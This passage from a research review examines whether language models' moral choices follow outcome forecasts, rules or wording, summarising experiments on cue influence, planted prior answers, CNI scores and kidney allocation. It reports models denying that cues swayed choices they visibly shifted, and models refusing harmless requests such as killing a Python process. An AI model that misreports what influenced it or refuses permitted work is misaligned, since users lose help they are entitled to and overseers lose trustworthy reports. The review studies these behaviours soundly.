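A more direct approach is to try to influence a choice with something irrelevant and then ask the model to explain the choice. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. They then added a short cue, such as a statement that the user would prefer to save the young, and in a separate run they added a matching cue for the old. They also adapted the method to BBQ, a test of social bias, and to DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral problems.

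The cues shifted choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points on the rescue task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Rerunning the original prompts shifted choices by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points. Some cues backfired, so that a model told to favour the old chose them less often.

After a sample of these choices, the researchers asked two models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had succeeded. In conditions where a cue had backfired, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected them in 78 per cent of trials. In one such reply, GPT-5.2 noted a remark about people preferring to save the elderly and added, "I still picked B because it saves more people (3 vs 2)". This seems to fit the justification view, because the remark shifted the model's choices but the model gave the outcome as its reason.

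The 78 per cent figure mostly describes one model in one setting, because GPT-5.2 with its reasoning off produced 5,100 of the 5,200 trials behind it. DeepSeek V3.2 produced the other 100, and 92 of its responses included an admission of the influence. So did 62 per cent of DeepSeek's responses in the rescue trials from conditions where the cue had worked as intended.

Many of the denials may also be true. When the user expressed a preference for saving the old, GPT-5.2's rate of choosing them fell from 42 to 26 per cent. If the cue pushed choices only in that direction, it changed 16 in every 100, and a model with perfect insight into its own choices would correctly deny the influence in the other 84. A high denial rate would be much stronger evidence of misreporting if the cue had changed nearly every choice.

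With reasoning switched on, the models often mentioned the cues openly. Blandfort and colleagues examined cases where a model had chosen the smaller group after a cue. When they could identify a main reason in the chain of thought, it was usually the cue. Cues had larger effects when the model wrote that it would follow them, and typically no effect when it wrote that it rejected them. But some choices shifted a lot without any mention of the cue.

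The justification view also assumes that once a model has an answer, that answer affects what it writes next. Wang and Koch (2026) tested part of this assumption in *Beyond Sycophancy*. Eight models first rated 78 dilemmas on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). Wang and Koch then presented each dilemma again and falsely told the model that it had previously given a different rating. They counted the model as adopting the false rating if it now gave that rating a higher probability than the one it had originally favoured.

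Three older models adopted the planted answer in 80 to 100 per cent of trials. Five newer models did so in 12 to 42 per cent, and GPT-5.4 did so least often. The rate also depended on the answer's supposed source. GPT-4o adopted 91 per cent of answers attributed to itself, 44 per cent of those attributed to the user and 17 per cent of those attributed to another AI.

Wang and Koch then argued against the adopted answers, and individual models kept between 26 and 86 per cent of theirs. They compare this to the way people defend positions they have committed to. But the follow-up prompt repeated the false statement, so the models may have been responding to the original cue again. The experiment does show that a supposed earlier answer can shift a model's next answer towards it, though much less in newer models. The models gave only ratings, so any effect on their reasons or forecasts is unknown.

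### Biased forecasts can still produce the choice

Of these studies, only Liu and Ditto's measured forecasts, and its subjects were people. Samway, Madur and Kasat measured the kinds of reasons given. Blandfort and colleagues recorded choices, reasons and the models' reports of what influenced them, while Wang and Koch recorded only ratings. The rescue task and the car dilemmas both stated their outcomes.

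On the justification view, a model's forecast changes to suit its advice. Counting the types of reasons a model gives would not detect this change, because "the three will probably recover" and "the three will probably die anyway" are both consequentialist reasons.

The difference that Samway and colleagues found between earlier and later reasons shows that a model's explanation depends on when someone asks for it, but the forecast may still have affected the choice. Suppose both the promise and the likely recoveries influence the model's advice that the doctor treat the three. Its later explanation may include only the recoveries, since the promise counted against the advice. That explanation would be selective, but the forecast would still have been one of the causes of the choice.

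A bias towards one option can distort a forecast, but the distorted forecast can still determine the choice. With the invented utilities used earlier, the model should advise breaking the promise only if it puts the three patients' chance of recovery above 60 per cent. Suppose it would normally write 50 per cent and advise keeping the promise, but the doctor's message hints at a wish to treat the three, so it writes 80 per cent and advises treating them.

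If changing the 80 back to 50 makes the model advise keeping the promise, the forecast was biased but still determined the advice. If the advice stays the same, the hint influenced it in some other way. All the findings from the studies of cues and planted answers are consistent with both possibilities.

Samway and colleagues report one result that favours the reply. Across models, how often a model saved the larger group correlated much more closely with the reasons written before a decision than with those written afterwards. They take this as a sign that chains of thought are more faithful than later explanations, but note that they can't establish causality. Experiments that rewrite or resample the reasoning, including some on stated motives and biased reasoning, test causality more directly.

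A separate test is needed to find out whether a choice shapes the forecast, and adding one question to Wang and Koch's method could provide it. The experimenter would tell the model that it had earlier advised keeping the promise, then ask how likely the three patients are to recover with the drug. Nothing about the patients has changed, so a lower forecast than usual would mean the model was adjusting its prediction to fit an answer, much as the readers of Liu and Ditto's essays did.

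A developer could also use the two tests together to decide what to fix. If the doctor's wishes distort the forecast and the forecast determines the advice, training the model to predict recoveries accurately should improve the advice. If the forecast is only a justification, the same training would make the prediction more accurate but leave the advice unchanged.

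## The view that rules and wording decide while outcomes are set aside

According to a third view, models can often accurately predict what each option would lead to, but a rule, a general reluctance to intervene or the wording of the request decides the choice. A model could forecast correctly that the three patients will recover and still advise the doctor to keep the promise. The forecast has little influence on the advice, whereas on the justification view the model distorts the forecast to fit the advice.

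To support this view, an experiment has to show what the model's choice depends on instead of the outcome. A single dilemma can't show this, because a model's advice to keep a promise could come from respect for promises, caution about changing a plan, or a reaction to the word "promise".

### The CNI model

Psychologists have the same difficulty explaining people's choices. Someone who refuses to push a large man in front of a trolley to save others may care little about those others, may believe that killing is forbidden, or may dislike intervening in general. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews research that uses the *CNI model* to estimate these three influences separately: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Each lies between 0 and 1, and an I below 0.5 means a preference for action.

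The method needs four versions of each scenario. In one scenario, a student in a hospital has a contagious virus. In two versions, the question is whether the hospital's director should give her a drug that would stop the virus from spreading but would kill her. A norm against killing forbids this. In the other two, the question is whether the director should take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment that would save her life, although the virus might then spread. A norm of rescue requires this. In each pair, the virus kills older people and children in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other. When the virus is deadly, giving the drug would do more good than harm, but sending the student home would do more harm than good.

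The CNI model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the answer follows the balance of benefits and costs. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If neither has decided the matter, the answer is inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. These steps give four equations for the chance of acting:

| | Benefits exceed costs | Costs exceed benefits |
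|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids the act | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| A norm requires the act | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

Researchers record how often people act in each version and then find the values of C, N and I that best reproduce those rates. Suppose that C = 0.1, N = 0.7 and I = 0.6. The chance of doing a forbidden act whose costs exceed its benefits is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. If the benefits exceed the costs, the chance rises by C, to 0.208. For a required act, the chances are 0.738 and 0.838. Changing the norm therefore shifts the chance of acting by 0.63, compared with 0.10 for changing the balance of outcomes.

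The estimates depend on the order of the steps. If the norm comes first, the same four rates give N = 0.63 and C = 0.27, because the norm leaves 37 per cent of the answers open and consequences decide 27 per cent of those. Gawronski and Ng accept that the order is arbitrary, but report that a reanalysis with the norm first reached the same conclusions about people. The method in *CAN Algorithm* avoids choosing an order by using the differences between the rates, which are 0.10 and 0.63 here.

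A low C shows that changing the given outcomes had little effect on the answers, but not why. Gawronski and Ng stress that the three numbers describe patterns of answers, not the thinking behind them. N is also not fully separate from outcomes, because the norms concern the immediate effect on one person, such as the student's death. That death is certain in the drug versions, while the harm to others in the quarantine versions is only a risk. Among the factors that Gawronski and Ng reviewed, uncertainty about outcomes had by far the largest effect on C in people, lowering it. A language model that discounted distant and uncertain effects could therefore look like it was following rules while choosing by expected outcomes.

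### CNI results for language models

Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, gave three open models 12 scenarios in four versions each. The models had to say whether the act was acceptable, rate their certainty and give no explanation. In the condition where the prompt said nobody could observe the decision, they accepted the acts at these rates:

| Model | Forbidden, benefits exceed costs | Forbidden, costs exceed benefits | Required, benefits exceed costs | Required, costs exceed benefits | C | N | I |
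|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0% | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama3-8B | 9% | 8% | 75% | 58% | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 58% | 75% | 92% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Norms had more influence than consequences in all three models, as the third view predicts. The difference is large for Qwen and Llama. DeepSeek-R1 accepted most acts of every kind, so neither norms nor consequences explain much of its behaviour. Its low I score might reflect a tendency to answer "yes" rather than a preference for action, because accepting the act in the published example means answering "yes".

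Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on C, but they accepted required acts more often when the acts did more harm than good. Because C can't be negative, a model that responds to outcomes in the wrong direction gets the same score as one that ignores them. The reversal may not mean much, because each rate depends on only 12 scenarios, and a gap of 17 points is a difference of two scenarios. Wu and Deng ran each version ten times, but they set the randomness in the models' answers to zero, so the repeats added almost no information. Gawronski and Ng also say researchers should stop using one of the 12 scenarios, about paying a ransom for a kidnapped journalist, because people's answers to it didn't reliably reflect the change of norm.

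People also give more weight to norms than to consequences in these scenarios. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* reports a C of 0.12, an N of 0.25 and an I of 0.45 for a group of Chinese participants. The comparison with Llama is rough, because that study asked people what they would do and selected many of them for heavy internet use. But Llama's C of 0.05 isn't far enough below 0.12 to be evidence of a failing found only in machines.

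In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models rated dilemmas from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), first alone and then after discussion with one or two copies of themselves. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to help others, all six rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. The outcomes in the scenarios hadn't changed, so the weight a model gives to outcomes or norms evidently isn't fixed.

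The CNI scenarios were supposed to show which of the two had changed. Earlier research had traced a similar shift in human groups entirely to a higher C. With the six models pooled, ratings rose significantly only for acts that a norm required and that did more good than harm. Keshmirian and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups had become more sensitive to outcomes. But under the equations above, the chance of acting in that version is 1 − (1 − C)(1 − N)I, which rises if C rises, if N rises or if I falls, so a change in that version alone doesn't show which of these happened. The result was also only just significant (p = 0.045).

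GPT-4.1 became more accepting only of acts that broke a norm but produced the best result, which is consistent with it having begun to make exceptions to its rules. Llama 3.3 also became more accepting of those acts, but it became more accepting of some decisions with the worst overall results too, so greater attention to outcomes can't fully explain its shift.

### Judging people responsible without acting on it

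Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, looked for a different disconnection, between a model's judgment of blame and its decision about treatment. They tested 12 models, seven of them with reasoning both on and off, for 19 configurations in total. In their main scenarios, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while patient B drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly. The models answered the same questions as people in an earlier study, as if they were participants in it.

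On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated patient B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. Models with reasoning also gave ratings close to people's for patient B's responsibility for the disease and for missing out on the transplant, while models without reasoning gave lower ratings on both.

People and models no longer agreed when asked who should get the kidney. People gave it to patient A 67.6 per cent of the time, reasoning models 9.4 per cent and other models 24.7 per cent. Nearly all configurations mostly left the decision to chance. When asked whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of patient B's behaviour, models averaged 5.6 out of 7 and people 3.9. Llama 4 Scout was an exception and almost always chose patient A, while GPT-5.4 mini chose patient B in about a fifth of trials, which people hardly ever did.

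Turning reasoning on raised the responsibility ratings in five of the seven models tested both ways, but didn't bring their allocations closer to people's. Hosseini and colleagues also read the reasoning from cases where a model had rated patient B highly responsible and still chosen at random. Most of these texts described B as responsible, then cited fairness or equal treatment as the reason to disregard that.

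In the name of this gap, "consequence" means what happens to a patient because of a judgment of blame, not a predicted outcome. The study collected judgments about whether patient B caused the illness, but no predictions of how well patient B would do with a new kidney. The kidney scenarios also made the two patients medically equal, so a model that chose purely by expected outcomes would have had no reason to prefer either of them. Tossing a coin is therefore compatible even with the view that forecasts drive choices.

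In one variation, about hip replacements, smoking hadn't caused the patient's condition but would complicate recovery from surgery, which gave the models an outcome to predict. Models chose the non-smoker 23 per cent of the time in this variation, compared with 16 per cent for kidneys and 12 per cent for lung cancer treatment. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku always chose at random in the other two settings but chose the non-smoker in 85 per cent of the hip trials, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 33 to 73 per cent. The difference wasn't significant across all the models, and a few of them account for most of it. Still, these few may have given weight to an expected outcome in a setting where they mostly gave no weight to blame.

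*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examines models' predictions of what people will do, rather than of the consequences. The researchers gave six models scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. In separate prompts, they asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it and whether the model would. On average, the models said more than 90 per cent of the time that reporting was right and that they would do it. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often the closer the relationship.

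This needn't be an inconsistency, although the researchers call it one. Someone who thinks reporting is right has no obvious reason to protect a brother just because most people would. The study does show that a model can make a detailed prediction about a situation and then decide as if the prediction were irrelevant. A prediction about what would happen to the brother or the victim would have tested the third view more directly.

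### Consequence-blindness

The most direct evidence that wording can override outcomes comes from research on how models decide whether to refuse requests that might be dangerous. This isn't a moral dilemma like the doctor's, but the choice ought to depend on its consequences. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) use the term *consequence-blindness* for decisions that follow how alarming a request sounds and neglect the harm an answer could do. They give the example of a model refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, because the question contains the word "kill".

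The test, CB-Bench, has four versions of each of 150 requests, on subjects such as lockpicking, gene editing and anonymous payments. Each version combines a background sentence that makes the request sound suspicious or innocent with a question whose answer would be dangerous or harmless. The informative versions are the two in which the background doesn't match the danger of the answer. In these, a model led by wording would answer the dangerous question because the background is innocent and refuse the harmless question because the background is suspicious.

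All 12 models tested answered some dangerous questions that sounded innocent and refused some harmless ones that sounded suspicious. GPT-OSS-20B answered 17 per cent of the dangerous questions and refused 46 per cent of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 84 per cent of the dangerous questions and refused 9 per cent of the harmless ones. Models that made fewer errors of one kind usually made more of the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that these errors are widespread and that models neglect outcomes.

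The paper's own figures support the weaker conclusion that wording had an effect, but a smaller one than the danger of the question. All 12 models answered the harmless but suspicious-sounding questions more often than the dangerous but innocent-sounding ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if wording mattered more than outcomes. GPT-OSS-20B answered 54 per cent of the harmless questions and 17 per cent of the dangerous ones. The DeepSeek model answered 91 and 84 per cent, so its high rate on dangerous questions was due less to misleading wording than to its answering nearly everything.

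Wu and colleagues then looked for information about outcomes inside a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to read a property from a model's internal activity. They trained it on requests whose wording matched how dangerous they were, and tested it on requests whose wording was misleading. The probe could get the misleading requests right only if it had learned to detect danger rather than suspicious wording. It did badly in the model's early layers, identified the dangerous requests almost perfectly in the middle layers, and became less accurate again in the later layers.

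This is close to what the third view describes. Part-way through its computation, the model holds information that distinguishes dangerous questions from harmless ones, but its answer doesn't reliably reflect that information. However, a successful probe shows only that a classifier can read the information, and the model may not use it. Recognising a dangerous question, such as one about explosives, is also easier than predicting what the user would do with the answer.

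As a remedy, the researchers built *CS-Chain-4k*, a set of 4,000 requests paired with responses in which a larger model reasons about the consequences of answering before it decides. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on this set. For comparison, they trained a second copy on SafeChain-4k, which pairs the same requests with responses that contain general safety reasoning, and a third copy on the SafeChain-4k responses with the reasoning removed.

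| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Dangerous questions answered | Harmless questions answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 61% | 74% | 13 points |
| Responses without reasoning | 15% | 31% | 16 points |
| General safety reasoning | 20% | 45% | 26 points |
| Reasoning about consequences | 17% | 47% | 30 points |

After learning to reason about consequences, the model answered far fewer dangerous questions, but it also refused 53 per cent of the harmless ones, twice as many as before. A model that refused more of everything would show the same two changes, so the difference in the last column better measures whether the model had begun to weigh outcomes. That difference more than doubled, from 13 to 30 points. General safety reasoning also produced most of that gain, leaving about 5 points for the focus on consequences. A second model, Mistral-7B, gave similar results. On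 XSTest, another collection of harmless requests with alarming words, the trained Qwen model answered slightly more than the original, 71 per cent against 66, so the added caution doesn't extend to every kind of harmless request.

### Defect or principle

Refusing to help someone stop a computer program is a defect, since no moral rule forbids helping. Many ethicists defend giving two patients an equal chance of a kidney. The doctor's case lies between these two, because advice to keep the promise could come from a considered rule or from a habit of favoring whatever the prompt presents as an obligation.

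Hosseini and colleagues argue that the models they tested acted on principle. The models rated allocation by blame as unfair, and they preferred chance whether the option was worded as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". They also preferred it when asked about allocation without first being asked about responsibility. The researchers accept that training probably strengthened this preference, because developers penalise answers that look discriminatory. But they don't think training explains all of it, since the models also rated allocation by blame as unfair and reasoning didn't weaken the preference.

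That argument doesn't rule out much. The same training could teach a model to choose at random, to call the alternative unfair and to write about equal treatment in its reasoning. But a preference that comes from training can still be a principle, just as people's principles can come from their upbringing. How the model chooses when the case changes is better evidence than where its preference came from.

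A model that applies a moral principle should change its advice when the facts that give the principle force change, but not when only the wording does. Suppose the first patient tells the doctor, "You don't have to keep your promise." The promise no longer binds, so a model that applies a principle about promises should now advise treating the three. A model that reacts to the word "promise" would still advise keeping it, and might stop doing so if the doctor described the same commitment in other terms.

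The next change is to remove the promise, so that the doctor owes neither patient anything and can give the drug to the one who is much more likely to recover with it. A model that had ignored its forecast to follow a rule about promises should now use it, but a model that can't connect forecasts to choices would still ignore it. The hip replacement results are the closest to this test, and they suggest that some models do start to use outcomes when a case includes a reason to.

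Raising the stakes in a dilemma tests whether a model's advice follows its stated rule. Under a rule that promises bind regardless of the consequences for others, the advice should be the same whether three patients are affected or three hundred. If the rule allows breaking a promise to prevent a disaster, the advice should change somewhere between those numbers, and at roughly similar stakes in stories about a lifeboat or a flood.

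An experimenter can also check whether a model that seems to follow a rule just prefers to do nothing, by comparing cases where the rule requires action with cases where it forbids it. Wu and Deng's results for Qwen partly fit such a preference. Qwen rejected every forbidden act but accepted only half of the required ones, and it would have accepted more of the required acts if it were firmly committed to the norms.

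Some findings fit both a model that acts on principle and one that has merely learned that rule-following answers earn approval. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, adding a passage about consequences rarely changed decisions. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports that reasoning made two open models slightly less willing to break a rule to protect someone.

All of these tests also need to measure what the model expects to happen. On the third view, the model's forecast is accurate but has little influence on its choice. Wu and Deng supplied the outcomes, and Hosseini and colleagues asked about blame, so neither study measured the model's forecast. Suppose a model advises keeping the promise and, when asked separately, puts the three patients' chance of recovery at 50 per cent. That is below the 60 per cent threshold in the earlier example, so the model may not have set the outcome aside.

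## Whether choices change when the outcomes in a scenario change

The simplest way to test whether outcomes affect a model's choices is to change the outcomes described in the prompt and see whether the choices change. If the model chooses by expected results, it should break a rule more often when breaking it clearly does more good. The amount of good should make little difference if its choices depend on rules and wording instead.

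### Spelling out the benefit of breaking a rule

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) starts from 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break your promises". In one, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, which the researchers checked by hand. The consequentialist variation, available for 269 of the dilemmas, states a benefit of breaking the rule, such as that killing the leader "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang". The emotional variation of the hostage dilemma adds the hostages' terrified screams, and the relational one replaces the hostages with "your family".

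Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times with its reasoning turned off, ten times for each combination of three ways of asking the question and two orders of the options. The *contextual preference shift* is the chance that a model breaks the rule in the variation minus the chance that it breaks the rule in the original. If a model chooses to kill the leader in 18 of 60 answers to the original and 24 of 60 answers to the variation, the shift is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

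Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, most of them by 5 to 15 points. Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of each dilemma. The model averages below combine the paper's figures for each developer on the 108 dilemmas that have all three variations.

| Variation | What it adds | Average shift, 22 models | Average shift, 132 people |
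|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | A benefit of breaking the rule | About 10 points | 8.3 points |
| Emotional | Vivid suffering that breaking the rule would relieve | About 6 points | 10.5 points |
| Relational | A close relationship with the person affected | About 5 points | 12.2 points |

Models responded most to the stated benefit, while people responded most to the close relationship. But with only 20 dilemmas, it is uncertain whether the relationship affected people more than the benefit did. The plausible range for people is 4 to 13 points for the consequentialist variation and 5 to 19 for the relational one. People were also told to go with their gut feeling, which may have reduced the influence of consequences on their choices.

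Some models still usually kept to the rule when the dilemma stated the benefit of breaking it. OpenAI's four models broke the rule 29 per cent of the time in the original dilemmas and about 39 per cent of the time in the consequentialist variation, while Meta's four models went from 46.5 to about 55 per cent. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as models that often did, so a model can mostly obey a rule and still respond to what breaking it would achieve.

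The effect of stating a benefit depended on the rule. It raised promise-breaking by an average of 12.7 points across 12 dilemmas, but cheating by only 0.4 points across 27. Models may follow the rule against cheating more strictly, or the benefits in those dilemmas may have been less compelling.

Stating the benefit shifted the choices of large models only slightly more than those of small ones. Among models of known size, the shift was 10.8 points for those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and 11.7 points for those with more than 100 billion. The relational shift grew much more, from 3.1 to 10.7 points. This doesn't support the idea that larger, more capable models give more weight to stated benefits, but the comparison is weak because the largest group contained only two models, both from DeepSeek.

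In a few cases, models reversed their choices completely. One dilemma was whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the text stated the harm that a ban would prevent, people shifted moderately, but some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it. Models from the GPT-4 and Claude families also reversed completely when the emotional variation mentioned "sleepless nights and anxiety". That phrase also describes a harm, so the models may have been responding to an outcome in both variations.

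In contrast, when a scenario contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three variations changed people's answers a lot but barely changed the models'. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training models to follow instructions makes them treat a command inside a story as binding. If so, these cases fit the view that rules and wording can override outcomes, even in models that respond to outcomes elsewhere.

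### Emphasis or information

A 10-point shift could occur without the models learning anything new about the outcome. Sauter and Schirmer told GPT-4o to keep the core outcomes fixed and change only how prominent they were. The original hostage dilemma already implies that innocent people may die, so a sentence stating this gives no new information to a model that had already inferred it. The sentence could still change the model's choice by drawing attention to the benefit.

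However, the variation sometimes changes the facts. The original doesn't include whether the gang will commit further crimes, so that part of the sentence is arguably new. The average shift therefore combines responses to emphasis and to new information, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

Every addition also supports breaking the rule, so a model might treat the extra sentence as a hint about which answer the user wants. In the experiments by Blandfort and colleagues described earlier, short cues such as a user's stated preference shifted choices by 12 to 18 points without changing any outcome. The dilemmas and models were different, but a hint can evidently produce a shift of 10 points.

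The same study's relational variation replaces strangers with family, which changes who is in danger but not how many people are in danger or what will happen to them. It still produced a shift about half as large as stating a benefit did. A morally irrelevant sentence of similar length would be a better control, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that their study lacks such controls.

Random variation in the answers can't explain the average shift of 10 points, although it could produce a shift that large in a single dilemma. The paper doesn't report how far two runs of an identical dilemma differ, but the number of answers allows an estimate. With 60 answers per version, the typical error in the shift for a single dilemma is at most about 9 points. These errors largely cancel across 269 dilemmas, so the typical error in the average shift is about half a point.

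When Sauter and Schirmer retested two models with reasoning turned on, GPT-5.1's consequentialist shift changed little, from 5.3 to 6.2 points, while that of the small open model Qwen3-8B fell from 17.5 to 11.6. Qwen's shift shrank mainly because it broke the rule less often when the prompt stated the benefit. In the original dilemma, which doesn't state the benefit, its rate of rule-breaking rose by only 0.3 points, so if reasoning led Qwen to foresee the benefit there, that barely changed its choices.

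### Adding consequences for both options

*Moral Safety in LLMs* added a bad consequence to each option in 100 dilemmas, rather than a benefit to one option, and models kept the same decision in 73 to 97 per cent of them. This may not conflict with the results above, because bad consequences on both sides can leave the balance between the options much as it was. In one dilemma, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students. If the teacher stays silent, the bullying gets worse and the teacher is eventually dismissed. If the teacher reports it, the friend finds out and the friendship ends. The human annotators favoured reporting both before and after they read these consequences, so a model that did the same would not have been ignoring them.

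Counting changed decisions also misses smaller effects. Suppose a model would advise breaking a promise 10 per cent of the time without the consequences and 30 per cent of the time with them. Its most likely answer is the same in both cases, so it would count as unchanged. An average shift of 10 points, like the one Sauter and Schirmer found, would reverse the most likely answer only in dilemmas where the model was already nearly undecided, so the two sets of results are compatible.

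Some decisions might have changed even without a change to the prompt. The researchers give no figure for repeated runs of an identical prompt, but they set the randomness in the models' answers to zero, so repeats would probably have agreed most of the time. In Madur's experiments, which used other dilemmas and settings, a model's verdict varied between repeats in at most 7 of 100 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Madur also tested, changed its decision in 16 of the 100 dilemmas here. That is probably more than repetition alone would produce, but any extra text might change a close decision, and the researchers didn't test neutral text of the same length.

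Adding text about the consequences changed some of the models' decisions but did not reliably bring them closer to those of people who had read the same text. Three annotators chose an option for each dilemma before reading the consequences and again afterwards. A model that used the consequences as the annotators did should agree more with their second votes once it has the same text. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 74.5 to 79.0 per cent, but Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 78 to 67 per cent, and the other models showed no consistent pattern. This is a rough standard, because the annotators often disagreed with one another.

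### Changing what depends on the act

An older method changes the facts more cleanly. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) began with *causal graphs*, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. They used GPT-4 to turn the graphs into 50 stories with eight versions each. The versions differ in whether a harm is a means to a good result or a side effect, whether the harm would happen anyway, and whether someone causes it or fails to prevent it.

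In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would keep residents from using it for a while. In the avoidable version, the residents keep the park if she does nothing. In the unavoidable version, they lose it anyway because the city has ordered construction there. Noor renovates the park and the residents lose it in both versions, but the loss depends on her only in the avoidable one.

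On ten of the stories, GPT-4 and Claude 2 rated acts as more permissible when the harm was unavoidable, as people did. Someone comparing outcomes would do the same, because a harm that happens either way is no reason to prefer one option. But both models also rated acts as less permissible when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect, even though the amounts of harm and good were about the same in both cases. Outcomes therefore influenced their judgments but did not fully determine them. Whether someone acted or failed to act had no clear effect.

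These models are now old, and they rated other people's acts instead of choosing what to do themselves. The study also doesn't show whether the amount of harm mattered. Fränken and colleagues wrote versions with mild and severe harm but used only the mild ones in the main experiment, because severe harm can hide the other effects.

### Varying outcomes by degrees

Varying the probability of an outcome would help to show whether a model is responding to the information about that outcome or to the emphasis on it. The doctor could tell the model that the three patients have a 30 per cent chance of recovering with the drug, and change the figure to 50, 70 or 90 per cent in other conversations. All four versions draw about the same attention to recovery, so if the model's advice differs between them, the number is the most likely reason.

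The invented utilities used earlier put the threshold for breaking the promise at 60 per cent, so most of the change in advice should come near that figure. A model that responds to any mention of recovery would give much the same advice at 30 per cent as at 90. If advice to break the promise became steadily more common as the probability rose, with no sharp change near 60 per cent, that would suggest that the model gives some weight to the probability but doesn't compare the two options precisely.

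The experimenter can also vary the number of patients while keeping the expected number of recoveries the same. Six patients with a 30 per cent chance of recovery each, three with a 60 per cent chance and two with a 90 per cent chance all give an average of 1.8 recoveries. If a model's advice depends only on this average, it should be the same in all three cases. If the model recommends breaking the promise for the six but not for the two, its advice may depend on the number of patients without accounting for their chances. The difference could also reflect a moral reason, such as giving more people a chance, so the experimenter would need to check whether the model's explanation includes that reason and whether its advice in other cases is consistent with it.

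Of the experiments described so far, the gambles that Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B come closest to this, but they involved only money. A model that multiplies correctly when only money is at stake may not do so when one option is to break a promise.

### Why the model's own forecast remains untested

In most of the models tested, stating a benefit makes rule-breaking moderately more likely, so these models probably don't ignore outcomes altogether. But even a perfect response to stated probabilities wouldn't show that a model uses its own forecasts. A model might change its advice at exactly 60 per cent when the prompt gives the probability, but follow a rule about promises when it has to estimate the probability itself.

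An experimenter could link the model's choices to its predictions by asking for a forecast in a separate conversation for each version of the scenario. In the hostage scenario, the question could be how likely the gang is to kill more people if its leader survives. Suppose the forecast is 40 per cent for the original and 70 per cent for the consequentialist variation. The added sentence has then changed the model's prediction, which may be why its choice changed. If the forecast is 70 per cent for both versions but the model chooses to kill the leader more often in the variation, the sentence has probably either changed how much weight the model gives to an outcome it already predicted or acted as a hint. Sauter and Schirmer recorded only choices, so any of these could explain their 10-point shift.

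## Whether a model's reported forecasts match its choices

A researcher can ask a model what it predicts, then compare the answer with what the model chooses in the same case. Researchers have mostly done this with medical cases and games, where they can look up or calculate the right answer. They need many cases, because a single forecast of 70 per cent is compatible with almost any advice.

### Asking twice about the same patient

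Yamin and colleagues gave models short descriptions of patients, such as a hospitalized man in his fifties or sixties with a certain abnormality on his electrocardiogram. In one conversation, they asked for the probability that the man had structural heart disease. In another, they gave the model the same description and asked whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. They classified the two answers from the second conversation as a choice to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer.

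So neither answer could influence the other. Experiments on people lack this safeguard, because people remember the beliefs they state, and stating a belief can change what they do afterwards.

A model that puts the chance of disease at 30 per cent and still diagnoses it may be contradicting itself, or it may weight a missed disease much more heavily than a false alarm. Because nobody knows these weights, Yamin and colleagues worked out two conditions, sufficiency and monotonicity, that a forecast should meet if it guides the choice, whatever the weights are.

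### Sufficiency

*Sufficiency* means that once we know the forecast, also knowing the choice doesn't help us predict the true outcome any better. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of being ill. In separate conversations, it recommends treating only 50 of them. Sufficiency fails here if 20 of those 50 turn out to be ill, compared with 10 of the others.

The forecast was accurate for the group, since 30 of the 100 patients were ill. But 20 of the 50 treated patients were ill, compared with 10 of the 50 untreated, so the choices reflected some information about who was ill that the forecasts did not. If the choices had used no information about illness beyond the forecasts, about 15 patients in each group would have been ill.

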